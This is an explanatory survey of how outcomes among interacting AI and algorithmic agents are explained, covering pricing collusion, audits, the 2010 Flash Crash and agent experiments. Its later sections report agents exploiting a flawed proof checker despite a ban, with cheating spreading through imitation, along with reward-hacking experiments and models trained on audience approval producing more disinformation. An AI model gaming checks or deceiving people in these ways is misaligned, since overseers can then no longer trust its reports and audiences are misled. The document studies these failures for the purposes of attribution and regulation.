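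The same lie loses money in a first-price auction. The rival's agent can profit whenever the price is below 0.5, so it keeps raising its bid. The lying user's agent pays what it bids, so it settles just above 0.5, and the user pays about 0.5 for something worth 0.4. In the first-price auction, users do best by reporting truthfully, apart from a loss that vanishes over time. The proof covers two agents whose algorithms rarely repeat actions that have done clearly worse than others, and it assumes that the long-run distribution of bids settles down. With the Q-learning bidders described earlier, however, the first-price auction produced the lower prices, so these incentives also depend on the kind of agent.

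Users' reports can have a large effect on revenue. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated an auction for two advertising slots in which each winner pays its own bid. The seller received 31% of the total value when two equally matched users reported truthfully, and 11% when they reported strategically. The agents used the same algorithm in both cases, so the drop in revenue came from the users' reports.

### Payments between agents

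Deployers may also be able to change the rewards that a rival's agent learns from. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each player decides in advance how much her agent will pay the other agents after each combination of actions.

The first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting is dominant and mutual defection earns each player 1/3. If player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns nothing. Player 1 can instruct her agent to pay slightly more than 1/3 whenever the other agent cooperates. The other agent then learns to cooperate, because the payment exceeds what it would earn by defecting, and player 1 keeps about 1.67 of the 2 she earns by defecting.

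In auctions, the seller bears the cost of such payments between agents. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction value the item at 1 and 0.5. Without payments, the first bidder wins at a price of about 0.5 and earns 0.5, and the second earns nothing. If the first bidder's agent pays the second's agent 0.25 whenever it bids zero, the first bidder earns about 0.56 and the second 0.25. The seller's average revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, according to the formulas of Kolumbus and colleagues. They prove that with two bidders, every equilibrium in payment policies leaves both bidders better off and the seller worse off.

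In a second-price auction, the seller's revenue can fall to zero. The bidder with the highest value offers the others a tiny payment for bidding zero. It also commits its own agent to paying out a very large sum if the agent bids anything other than the bidder's true value, so the agent learns to bid that value. The others cannot win at a profit, so their agents learn to bid zero and take the payment.

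These results are theoretical and assume that the players know one another's values and keep their payment policies fixed long enough for the agents to adapt. But they show that testing a firm's program in a simulated market can miss the effect of the payments. The bidding agents are ordinary learners, and in the first-price auction they would bid competitively in any simulation that left out the payments.

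### Choosing the algorithm

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) examines which settings firms would give their pricing programs if each considered only its own profit. Two designers each choose a learning rate, a rate of random experimentation and a discount factor for a Q-learning seller. Each setting has ten possible values, so a designer has 1,000 options, and the researchers simulated all one million pairs 40 times. The sellers choose among seven prices, and all customers buy from the cheaper seller. A designer's payoff is the seller's average profit over 40,000 rounds, including the rounds spent learning.

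In the only equilibrium, both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, random experiments 28% of the time and a low discount factor of 0.22. The resulting prices jumped around and were only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive prices came from pairs of settings in which at least one designer could have earned more by changing theirs. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that such prices require designers to coordinate, and that regulators should treat them as evidence of explicit collusion.

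The simulations do not fully support that conclusion. The designers could choose only a constant rate of experimentation, so the study did not test the declining rate behind the best-known result, that of Calvano and colleagues. Counting profits earned during learning also penalises experimentation that a firm could do in a simulator at no cost. Two firms can also end up with matching settings without an agreement, for instance by renting the same program or leaving its defaults unchanged.

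An engineer who controls a whole system could try to avoid the problem by giving every agent a learning rule that leads the group to the highest total reward. Some rules do this even though each agent sees only its own actions and rewards. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines whether each player would want to keep using such a rule. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 0.8 and the other earns nothing. When both agents follow the rule, they learn to cooperate, because that gives the highest total.

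Suppose one deployer keeps the rule but alters the rewards before its agent sees them, turning 0.8 into 0.9, 0.5 into 0.02 and 0.2 into 0.01. The total reward is now only 0.52 if both agents cooperate, but 0.9, the highest available, if the deployer's agent defects alone. The rule therefore leads the agents to the second outcome, and the deployer actually earns 0.8 instead of 0.5. As in the production example, a deployer gains by misinforming its own agent.

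The trick works against any rule of this kind because it relies only on what the rule guarantees. Shah and Marden conclude that for every such rule, there is some game in which a player gains by departing from it. This does not mean that a player can gain in every game. If all the agents have the same reward, for example, the best outcome for the group is also the best for each player.

### Control and cooperation

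A deployer may do badly because its agent pursued the wrong goal, or because the agents pursued the right goals but interfered with one another. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these problems in a model where each person (the "principal") delegates to one agent.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coast road worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the coast road. The motorway is the dominant choice, so both cars take it and get 3 each. If they split up, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4. If the passengers have the same preferences as the cars, this is purely a failure of cooperation. If one passenger would rather see the sea, that passenger's car also has a control problem.

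Sourbut and colleagues define four measures.

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. After putting both on a common scale, the measure is 1 minus half the distance between them, so it is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
- Individual capability is how far an agent gets from its worst possible response to the other agents (0) towards its best response (1).
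- Collective alignment is 1 minus the weighted average distance between each agent's preferences and those of the group as a whole.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the highest total payoff the agents manage to close, after an allowance for individual mistakes.

They prove a limit on how much the principals can lose, given these measures. In simulations of small random games, the principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. But even perfectly capable agents that share their principals' preferences may not maximize the principals' total payoff, because the agents may weigh some principals' interests more heavily than others'.

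For attribution, the measures are more useful for locating a problem than for explaining it. In a single round of the two-price game, sellers who both charge the low price score 1 for individual capability and 0 for collective capability. If both charge the high price, the scores are reversed, whether they are cooperating deliberately or never learned that undercutting is profitable. Sourbut and colleagues intended the measures not to depend on the mechanism that produces the outcome.

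Low alignment can also be deliberate rather than a control problem. The firm that reported a cost of 24 gave its agent preferences that differed from its own, and its profit rose from 100 to 112. Sourbut and colleagues do not model how principals choose agents in response to one another, so their alignment score cannot distinguish a deliberate mismatch like this from an accidental one.

### Training models to win an audience

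Most of these models assume that deployers can predict the results of their choices. This is harder with language models, as El and Zou (2025) showed in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 audience members simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

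After training with text feedback, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages in which it found each kind of harm, before and after this training.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
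| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and they did not consistently come with more wins. Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.5% of contests but misrepresented products more often, while Llama's posts won more often and contained less disinformation. The study's abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it is by pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

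El and Zou's experiment shows what can happen when a deployer rewards audience approval, but it does not test whether competition makes deployers choose that reward. They attribute the harm to market competition, but the two competing messages in training came from the same model, and a monopolist who wanted persuasive advertising could train a model the same way. Competing deployers would have some reason to reward approval, since human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

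*Evolving Deception* (2026) describes agents that revised their own strategies under competitive pressure and became more deceptive without being prompted to deceive. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns that deployers risk causing it when they train agents to maximise financial gain.

Evidence from real competition between developers is harder to interpret. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses data from LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Developers improved their models most in the categories where they lagged behind competitors. Rivalry could explain this, but so could the fact that catching up is usually easier than extending a lead.

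### Is everything an incentive effect?

If deployers' incentives explain what agents do, the market's rules presumably explain the deployers' incentives, and lawmakers' incentives explain the rules. Someone could conclude from this that the agents themselves never explain an outcome.

But an incentive affects an agent's behaviour only if somebody responds to it. A deployer may foresee what a choice will lead to, as the firm that reports a cost of 24 does, or may try several agents and keep the most profitable one without understanding how it works. A firm could adopt a Q-learning program in this second way without knowing whether it punishes price cuts. If the deployer could neither foresee the behaviour nor select for it, the incentive explains why somebody deployed an agent, but the explanation of the agent's behaviour has to come from the agent and its training.

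El and Zou used the same method and objective to train Qwen and Llama to write social-media posts, yet disinformation nearly tripled in one model's posts and fell in the other's. The objective cannot explain this contrast, so it must come from a difference between the models. Similarly, some of Lee's Gemini sellers stayed at a price that earned them less than half the competitive profit. A firm that compared agents by profit would have had no reason to select this behaviour.

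What deployers can foresee also changes over time. The first firm to train a model on audience approval might not expect false claims from a model it has told to be truthful. A firm that has read El and Zou's results can expect false claims and check for them. If it deploys the model anyway because the model sells more, its incentives become part of the explanation, even though the model and the training are the same as the first firm's.

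An analyst can test for deployers' influence by correcting the agents and then letting the deployers choose again, which is a re-learning test for the deployers. In the production example, an authority could reset both agents to the true cost of 30. The price would rise from 36 to 40, but each firm could then gain by reporting a lower cost, and the overproduction would return. If a correction lasts when deployers are free to undo it, they probably had little reason to want the original behaviour. If the behaviour returns, the analyst still has to check whether the deployers chose it again or retraining reproduced it by accident.

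## What can be concluded from records alone?

An investigator who arrives after something has gone wrong often cannot retrain the agents, change the rules or let the deployers choose again. The investigator may have only a record of what the agents did, such as a list of prices and sales.

In the production example from the previous section, that record would show a price of 36 and 12 units from each firm. If the investigator knows the demand and assumes that both firms maximise their profit, these figures imply that a unit costs 24 to make. The true cost was 30, but the firms had told their agents it was 24. The investigator cannot tell from the record whether the firms have low costs and produce the amount that maximises their profit, or have higher costs and produce more than that amount.

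### Many explanations for one record

Different combinations of payoffs and decision rules predict the same observations, so more observations of the same kind cannot show which combination is correct. Economists call this an identification problem.

Suppose a seller in the two-price game charges the high price in every round, whatever its rival charges. At least four explanations fit.

| What the seller wants | How it chooses |
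|---|---|
| The highest combined profit for both sellers | It picks the better price for this goal |
| The highest profit for itself | It picks the worse price for this goal |
| The lowest profit for itself | It picks the better price for this goal |
| Nothing | It always charges the high price |

Changing the payoffs would distinguish some of these explanations. If a government paid 4 to any seller who charged the high price, a seller who wanted the lowest profit would switch to the low price, and one who wanted the highest combined profit would not. But the second and third explanations lead to the same prediction in every possible game, because the choice that is worst for a seller trying to make money is also the one that is best for a seller trying to lose it.

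Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behavior alone can't determine what the person wants. In their model, a person has a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into a policy. For any reward and any policy, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. This holds even if we know the complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never came up.

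Choosing the simplest explanation may not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. "This agent wants nothing and follows this policy" is hardly any longer than the policy, and neither is "this agent wants to do exactly what it does." These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the way of choosing, as in the second and third rows of the table, also adds almost no length. The last step of their argument, that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases needs a longer program, is a conjecture that they support with evidence about human psychology.

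They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about which goals are plausible and which mistakes are typical, and cannot derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. Investigators of software have an advantage because a programmer usually had to write the reward down. With a language model, the written reward is weaker evidence of the goal, since the model may not pursue it.

#### Noise that fits anything

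Models that allow for random mistakes can have a similar problem. In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent adds a random error to the payoff of every action and then picks the action that looks best, while correctly anticipating how often the others will choose each action. Economists have used this model widely because it fits how people behave in experiments. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok, 2008) showed that the model can fit any distribution of behaviour in any game of simultaneous choices, even under strong restrictions on the errors.

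In the two-price game, for example, a seller's payoff is 2 to 3 higher from the low price than from the high price, depending on how often the rival charges the high price. Suppose a seller's error raises the apparent payoff of the high price by 4 with probability 0.9 and lowers it by 36 with probability 0.1. The error averages zero, yet the seller charges the high price 90% of the time. Errors with other sizes and probabilities could produce any other percentage between 0 and 100. A good fit is therefore no evidence about the sellers unless the researcher limited the possible errors beforehand.

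Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, agree that the model needs such limits before data can contradict it, and propose working directly with functions that turn payoffs into choice probabilities. For example, if these functions must give the better-paying action the higher probability, a seller who charges the high price 90% of the time when the low price pays more contradicts the model. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that does not require a specific formula for the errors. One condition it relies on is, roughly, that an action should not become less common when only its own payoff rises.

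### Assuming that agents learn well

An investigator who is willing to assume that agents learn reasonably well can recover a range of possible payoffs. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, did this for online advertising auctions, where earlier work had assumed that the bidders were at a Nash equilibrium. They assumed only that each bidder has little regret per period, compared with the best single bid in hindsight:

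regret = max over b′ of (1/T) Σₜ uₜ(b′) − (1/T) Σₜ uₜ(bₜ)

Here bₜ is the agent's bid in period t, and uₜ(b′) is what it would have earned in that period by bidding b′ while everyone else's bids stayed the same. Agents that are still changing their bids can have low regret, so assuming low regret is weaker than assuming equilibrium.

The analyst doesn't know v, the value of a click to the advertiser. But the auction platform keeps all the bids, so the analyst can replay the auctions with a different bid and see how the number of clicks and their total cost would have changed. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε, every alternative bid must satisfy

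v × (change in clicks) ≤ (change in cost) + ε.

Suppose an advertiser got 10 clicks a day for $10. A higher bid would have brought 14 clicks for $18, and a lower bid 6 clicks for $4. If the advertiser had zero regret, the comparison with the higher bid shows that a click is worth at most $2 to it, and the comparison with the lower bid shows at least $1.50. If the analyst allows a regret of $1 a day, the range widens to $1.25–$2.25.

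Sometimes no value per click would leave the bidder with zero regret. If the lower bid's 6 clicks had cost only $1, a click would have to be worth both at least $2.25 and at most $2. The smallest possible regret is then $0.50 a day, at a value of about $2.13. Analysts who want a single estimate often use the value with the least regret, as *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) does to estimate bidders' values from their bids.

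Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from the search engine Bing. They chose nine advertiser accounts whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour, and were therefore probably set by algorithms. For each advertisement, they looked for the value of a click that made the advertiser's bids perform closest to the best fixed bid. In almost 30% of cases, some value explained the bids with practically no error. In the rest, the advertiser earned less than the best fixed bid would have, by amounts spread fairly evenly up to about 40%. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the estimated value of a click.

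Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the bidding algorithms were still learning in the cases with large errors. The data would also fit an advertiser who cared about something other than clicks, or one whose value per click changed during the week, which the method assumes does not happen. The 60% figure also depends on the low-regret assumption, since nobody outside these companies knew what a click was worth to them. If an advertiser had given its bidding agent a false value, the method would tend to recover that value, because the agent learned to bid well for it.

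### Ruling out every explanation of one kind

An investigator can test whether any payoffs of a certain kind would fit the record, without estimating the payoffs. Economists call this a revealed-preference test. Carvajal, Deb, Fenske and Quah published one in 2013 for Cournot competition, in which firms selling identical goods each choose how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. The test needs only the market price and each firm's output in several periods. Demand may change between periods, but each firm's costs must stay the same, and the cost of producing one more unit must not fall as the firm's output rises.

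A firm that sells one more unit earns the price minus the cost of that unit, but loses a little on all its other units because the extra output lowers the price. At the firm's best output, the gain and the loss are equal. Since the drop in price is the same for every firm, each firm's margin on its last unit has to be proportional to its output.

| | Price | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
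| Period 1 | 12 | 20 | 60 |
| Period 2 | 7 | 25 | 65 |

In this invented record, B produces three times as much as A in period 1, so under Cournot competition B's margin on its last unit must be three times A's. B's margin cannot be more than the price of 12, so A's is at most 4 and A's last unit costs at least 8. In period 2, A produces more and sells at 7, so its last unit must cost less than 7. This contradicts the assumption that the cost of A's last unit does not fall as its output rises. So no demand curve and no costs of the permitted kind can explain both periods as Cournot competition.

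The rejection doesn't show what the firms were doing instead. A cartel that maximised combined profit would fit the figures if both firms could make every unit for 3. Two competitors would also fit if A's costs had dropped between the periods, and two programs that were still learning might fit too. Passing the test is even less informative with few observations. Either period alone would pass, because the investigator could choose costs that make the margins proportional.

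### German petrol stations

The best-known field study of pricing algorithms, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), used price records from German petrol stations. The records didn't show which stations had adopted pricing software, so the researchers inferred it by looking for stations where several aspects of pricing had changed abruptly at about the same time, such as how often the station changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals.

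*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) recounts a study by Assad and colleagues of stations that adopted pricing software. In places with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both had adopted the software, but there was no such increase when only one had. Prices did not change in places with only one station.

Better forecasts of demand do not easily explain this pattern, because they should also have helped stations without a competitor. The increase appears only when two adopters compete with each other, so competition between them must have changed in some way.

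The price records don't show what caused the change in the stations' pricing. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. A simple hand-written rule that matches every price cut within minutes could also make undercutting pointless. None of these requires the stations' owners to have agreed on anything.

It could also matter whether the two stations used the same program. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, simulated sellers whose programs learn only from the profit at the price they have just charged. Most of these programs settled at or near the Nash price. Prices stayed high only when a small number of sellers all used the same version of certain algorithms, including Q-learning. When sellers used different algorithms, prices soon became competitive.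 If the same holds for petrol, an investigator would need to know which software each station ran, which a change in pricing behaviour does not reveal.

### Auditing a seller's regret

Regulators could require firms to keep better records. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose requiring every pricing program to pass a statistical audit of the data it generates while in use. A program could not pass by behaving well only in a regulator's simulator, the way Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Under their definition, a seller is non-collusive if its prices are close to a best response to the market, including its rivals' prices.

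The audit uses a stricter kind of regret than the one for advertisers. Calibrated regret compares the seller's profit with what it could have earned by replacing each of its prices with another, using the same replacement every time that price came up:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)], where uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p)

Here pₜ is the price in round t, σ is the replacement rule, c is the seller's cost per unit and xₜ(p) is how much the seller would have sold at price p.

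One example shows why the stricter version, calibrated regret, is necessary. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and competition would lead to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. The second seller charges 0.66. The first can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less, so it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned it more, so its ordinary regret is not positive. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

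#### What the seller has to record

For every round, the seller must record the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability its program assigned to each possible price. It doesn't need any data from its rivals. The audit then has three steps.

1. The auditor estimates how much the seller would have sold at every price. If the program chose 0.60 with a probability of 10% in each of 1,000 rounds, it charged that price about 100 times. The auditor gives each of those sales ten times its normal weight, so that the 100 rounds stand in for all 1,000. This works because the program chose those rounds at random.
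2. The auditor doesn't know the seller's exact cost, so they calculate the calibrated regret for every cost in a plausible range and take the lowest.
3. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level.

The margin is large for a seller that rarely experiments, so it cannot pass by failing to collect evidence. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to a maximum of 1, the target is 0.05, and the regulator wants 95% confidence. Even if the program chose all ten prices equally often, the formula of Hartline and colleagues would require about 80 million rounds, or roughly 150 years at one price per minute. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the method suits very fast online markets better than petrol stations.

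In the 2024 version, the program also had to have some chance of choosing each price in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement, since a seller may have innocent reasons for avoiding some prices. For each untried price, the auditor now makes the assumption least favourable to the seller. Customers don't buy more when a price rises, so sales at an untried price can be no higher than sales at the next lower price that the program might have chosen. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

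The last assumption matters for cartels. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.1 always charges 0.50 and sells to 40% of customers, which earns 0.16 per round. The auditor would assume that a price of 0.45 sells to everybody and earns 0.35. The seller would therefore fail the audit, even though its pricing program has never tried a lower price and has no data on what one would earn.

#### What passing and failing mean

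A seller that passes the audit came close to a best response in one run, for at least one plausible cost, but its algorithm could still collude in other runs. For example, a program that chooses at random between a collusive and a competitive routine can pass whenever it picks the competitive one. The audit also has to cover every seller, because a rival can sometimes manipulate a program with no calibrated regret into charging high prices. In that case, the rival is the one that fails the audit. If all sellers have no calibrated regret at their true costs, prices cannot stay above the competitive level.

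A seller that fails the audit could have earned more by changing its price if its rivals' prices had stayed the same, but the audit doesn't show why it didn't. In the two-price game, two sellers who follow grim trigger have the same regret as two programs that never learned that undercutting is profitable. The audit therefore cannot distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they regard high prices sustained by punishment as collusive and see no good business reason to use a program that optimises badly.

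A seller can still pass the audit with high prices by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less, because the audit can detect only information that affects the seller's prices. It can also pass by pricing as if its costs were higher than they are.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang showed that the second can happen without any intention to deceive. In 100 runs of a million rounds each, they gave two Q-learning sellers their true costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost of 0.1, but at only 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible.

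They suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, and requiring outside suppliers of pricing programs to log the costs their customers enter. This would catch a program that overprices despite having the correct cost. To catch a firm that enters a false cost, as the firms in the production example did, the regulator would also have to check the log against the firm's accounts.

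### Evidence worth logging

The audit's data are enough to estimate regret but not to find the cause of an outcome. Most of the tests in earlier sections need information that a firm can easily save at the time but that an investigator may be unable to reconstruct later.

| What to save | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Each version of an agent's policy, with the dates it was in use | Pair it with new partners and calculate its best-response gain |
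| A language model's prompts, messages and memory | Resume the run from a chosen point with one thing changed |
| The rewards and costs given to the agent | Tell poor learning from good learning of the wrong goal |
| Random seeds and the probability of each choice | Replay the run, and estimate what other choices would have earned |
| The options that the agent and its deployer rejected | Find out whether they knew about a better or safer alternative |
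| The rules in force and the information each agent received | Run the same agents under different rules |

Rejected options are easy to overlook because they don't appear in prices or sales. If a Q-learning program settles on not undercutting its rival, a log of how often it had tried it earlier, and what happened next, would help show whether the rival's response made undercutting unprofitable or the program had tried it too rarely to learn whether it was profitable. For a language model, the log could include alternatives that the model considered in writing. These are weaker evidence, since the written reasoning may not have determined the choice, but they suggest which changes to test.

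Deployers reject options too. If a firm tried ten pricing programs and kept the most profitable one, an investigator without the results for the other nine might blame the program's training for behavior the firm had effectively chosen.

Random seeds can reproduce a run only with the exact version of the software, and a firm that rents a language model from another company may be unable to run the same version again. Saving the model's complete outputs at least preserves what happened. The firm also has a reason to edit an embarrassing log, or to record probabilities that its program did not use. Hartline, Long and Zhang point out that cryptography could prevent false reports of probabilities by letting a seller commit to its price probabilities and prove that it drew each price from them.

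## How have large unplanned failures been explained?

Several causes usually fit the record of a large failure, so an explanation is stronger if someone has removed the suspected cause from the real system, or from a good substitute, and seen what happens. Investigators have done this to very different degrees for a stock-market crash in 2010, an outbreak of cheating among mathematics agents in 2026, and an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

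### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. These figures come from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and the crash briefly erased $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010).

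The regulators' explanation, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes in part, begins with a large investor starting a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Investors were already nervous about the debt crisis in Greece. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. Press reports named the investor as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

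A program with this rule sells faster when trading is busier. To sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of the volume, it needs about 833,000 contracts to change hands. The program finished within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, so trading must have averaged roughly 42,000 contracts a minute. At half that rate, the program would have taken 40 minutes.

Trading volume can be high even when few buyers want to keep what they buy. Two firms that pass the same contracts back and forth, for example, raise the volume without adding lasting demand. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) reports the regulators' findings that most participants' systems automatically stopped trading after the sudden price change, but some high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, carried on. Their trading raised the volume, so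 the large sell orders went through faster.

This account combines a deployer's choice with other agents' policies. WatersTechnology notes that the seller could have sold the contracts as a block, handed them to a broker or managed the sale personally. A program that slowed down when prices fell might have done much less damage. But nobody can rerun the afternoon with a different program, so the regulators based their case on the order of events and a mechanism that fits them.

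#### Rival explanations

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reviews several other mechanisms that economists have proposed. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that a measure of "toxic" order flow, or trades by people who know more than those they trade with, had been rising before the crash. Cespa and Foucault pointed to a feedback loop in which prices become less informative as trading becomes harder, which makes trading harder still. Biais, Foucault and Moinas argued that fast traders' advantage in processing news could make the market fragile. All of these mechanisms could have operated alongside the sell order, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others.

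Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) compared E-mini trading on 6 May with trading on the three preceding days and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The crash can therefore be explained without a sudden change in these traders' policies. Their usual policies may still have contributed, because a policy that is harmless on a normal day can do damage when someone executes a very large order without regard to price.

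In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The plea establishes his misconduct, but it doesn't show how far prices would have fallen on 6 May without his orders.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) attributed the problem to the market's rules. Under continuous trading, an exchange processes orders one by one as they arrive, which rewards whoever is first by even a tiny margin, so firms compete on speed. They proposed collecting orders and clearing them together at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. Continuous trading may help explain why the market was vulnerable to such a crash, but it cannot explain why the crash happened that afternoon, because the same rule applied on calm days.

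#### Removing the fast traders in a simulation

*Rock around the Clock* (2014) comes closest to a counterfactual test, using a simulated market. It defines a flash crash as a price drop of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Such crashes occurred when the market had both slow and fast traders. When it had only slow traders, the crashes disappeared and prices became less volatile.

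In that simulation, crashes happened only when the fast traders were present. But removing them takes away their speed, their strategies and their share of the trading together, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three. The simulated crashes also arise from ordinary trading, with no outside trigger, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 75,000-contract order mattered. Dividing the blame between the seller and the fast traders would require a simulation that includes both, and good evidence that it resembles the real market.

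### One hundred agents on 71 mathematics problems

*Import AI 472*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, describes a 2026 experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 language-model agents to work on 71 mathematics problems, some of them previously unsolved. Every agent ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and every prompt forbade cheating and threatened to give cheaters no credit. An automatic checker graded the proofs. Each accepted proof went into a library that all the agents could read, and its problem left the pool.

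The agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found that the checker would accept a false proof that changed the meaning of some notation. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the ban |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
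| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed it |

Only 14 agents cheated, out of 38 that knew about the flaw. The result looks like a collective failure partly because the rules closed a problem to everyone else once a proof was accepted. A few agents with a quick way to cheat could therefore use up all the problems before most of the others noticed.

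The checker's contribution is the easiest to establish. If it had rejected the false proofs, the agents might still have tried to cheat, but they could not have "solved" the 34 problems this way. Accepting the proofs may also have encouraged other agents to cheat. Some agents saw false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat in their prompt was a bluff. Others repeatedly lost problems to cheaters while working on real proofs, and eventually gave up on honest work.

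All the agents ran the same model under the same ban, so neither the model nor the ban can explain why some cheated while others protested. Their different experiences during the run could plausibly explain it, as could chance. The agents' stated reasons favour the explanation from experience, though such reasons are weak evidence. The speed at which the cheating spread suggests imitation. But in the run that Clark describes, nobody hid the library from some agents or kept the solved problems open, so the run doesn't show how much of the cheating depended on imitation.

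The rules also limited what the whistleblowers could do. They sent reports to a feedback channel that nobody was monitoring at the time, and they could not remove a false proof from the library. Their failure therefore does not show that agents are unable to police one another whatever the rules are.

### Changing what the agents see

Experiments on programming agents supply some of the missing comparisons. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which agents cheat an automatic check. Each problem had one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

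Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid placed a teammate's cheat in a record of earlier work and varied the signs of approval around it. These signs were a label that marked the cheat as accepted and a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. The table combines results from three of the experiments.

| What the agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
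| Empty record, no sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| A cheat, with neither label nor sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A cheat with the label only | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| A cheat with the sentence only | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| A cheat with both | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Seeing a teammate's cheat made the largest difference, and the signs of approval added to it. This suggests the library in DeepMind's run could have spread cheating both by showing agents a method that worked and by showing them that the checker approved it.

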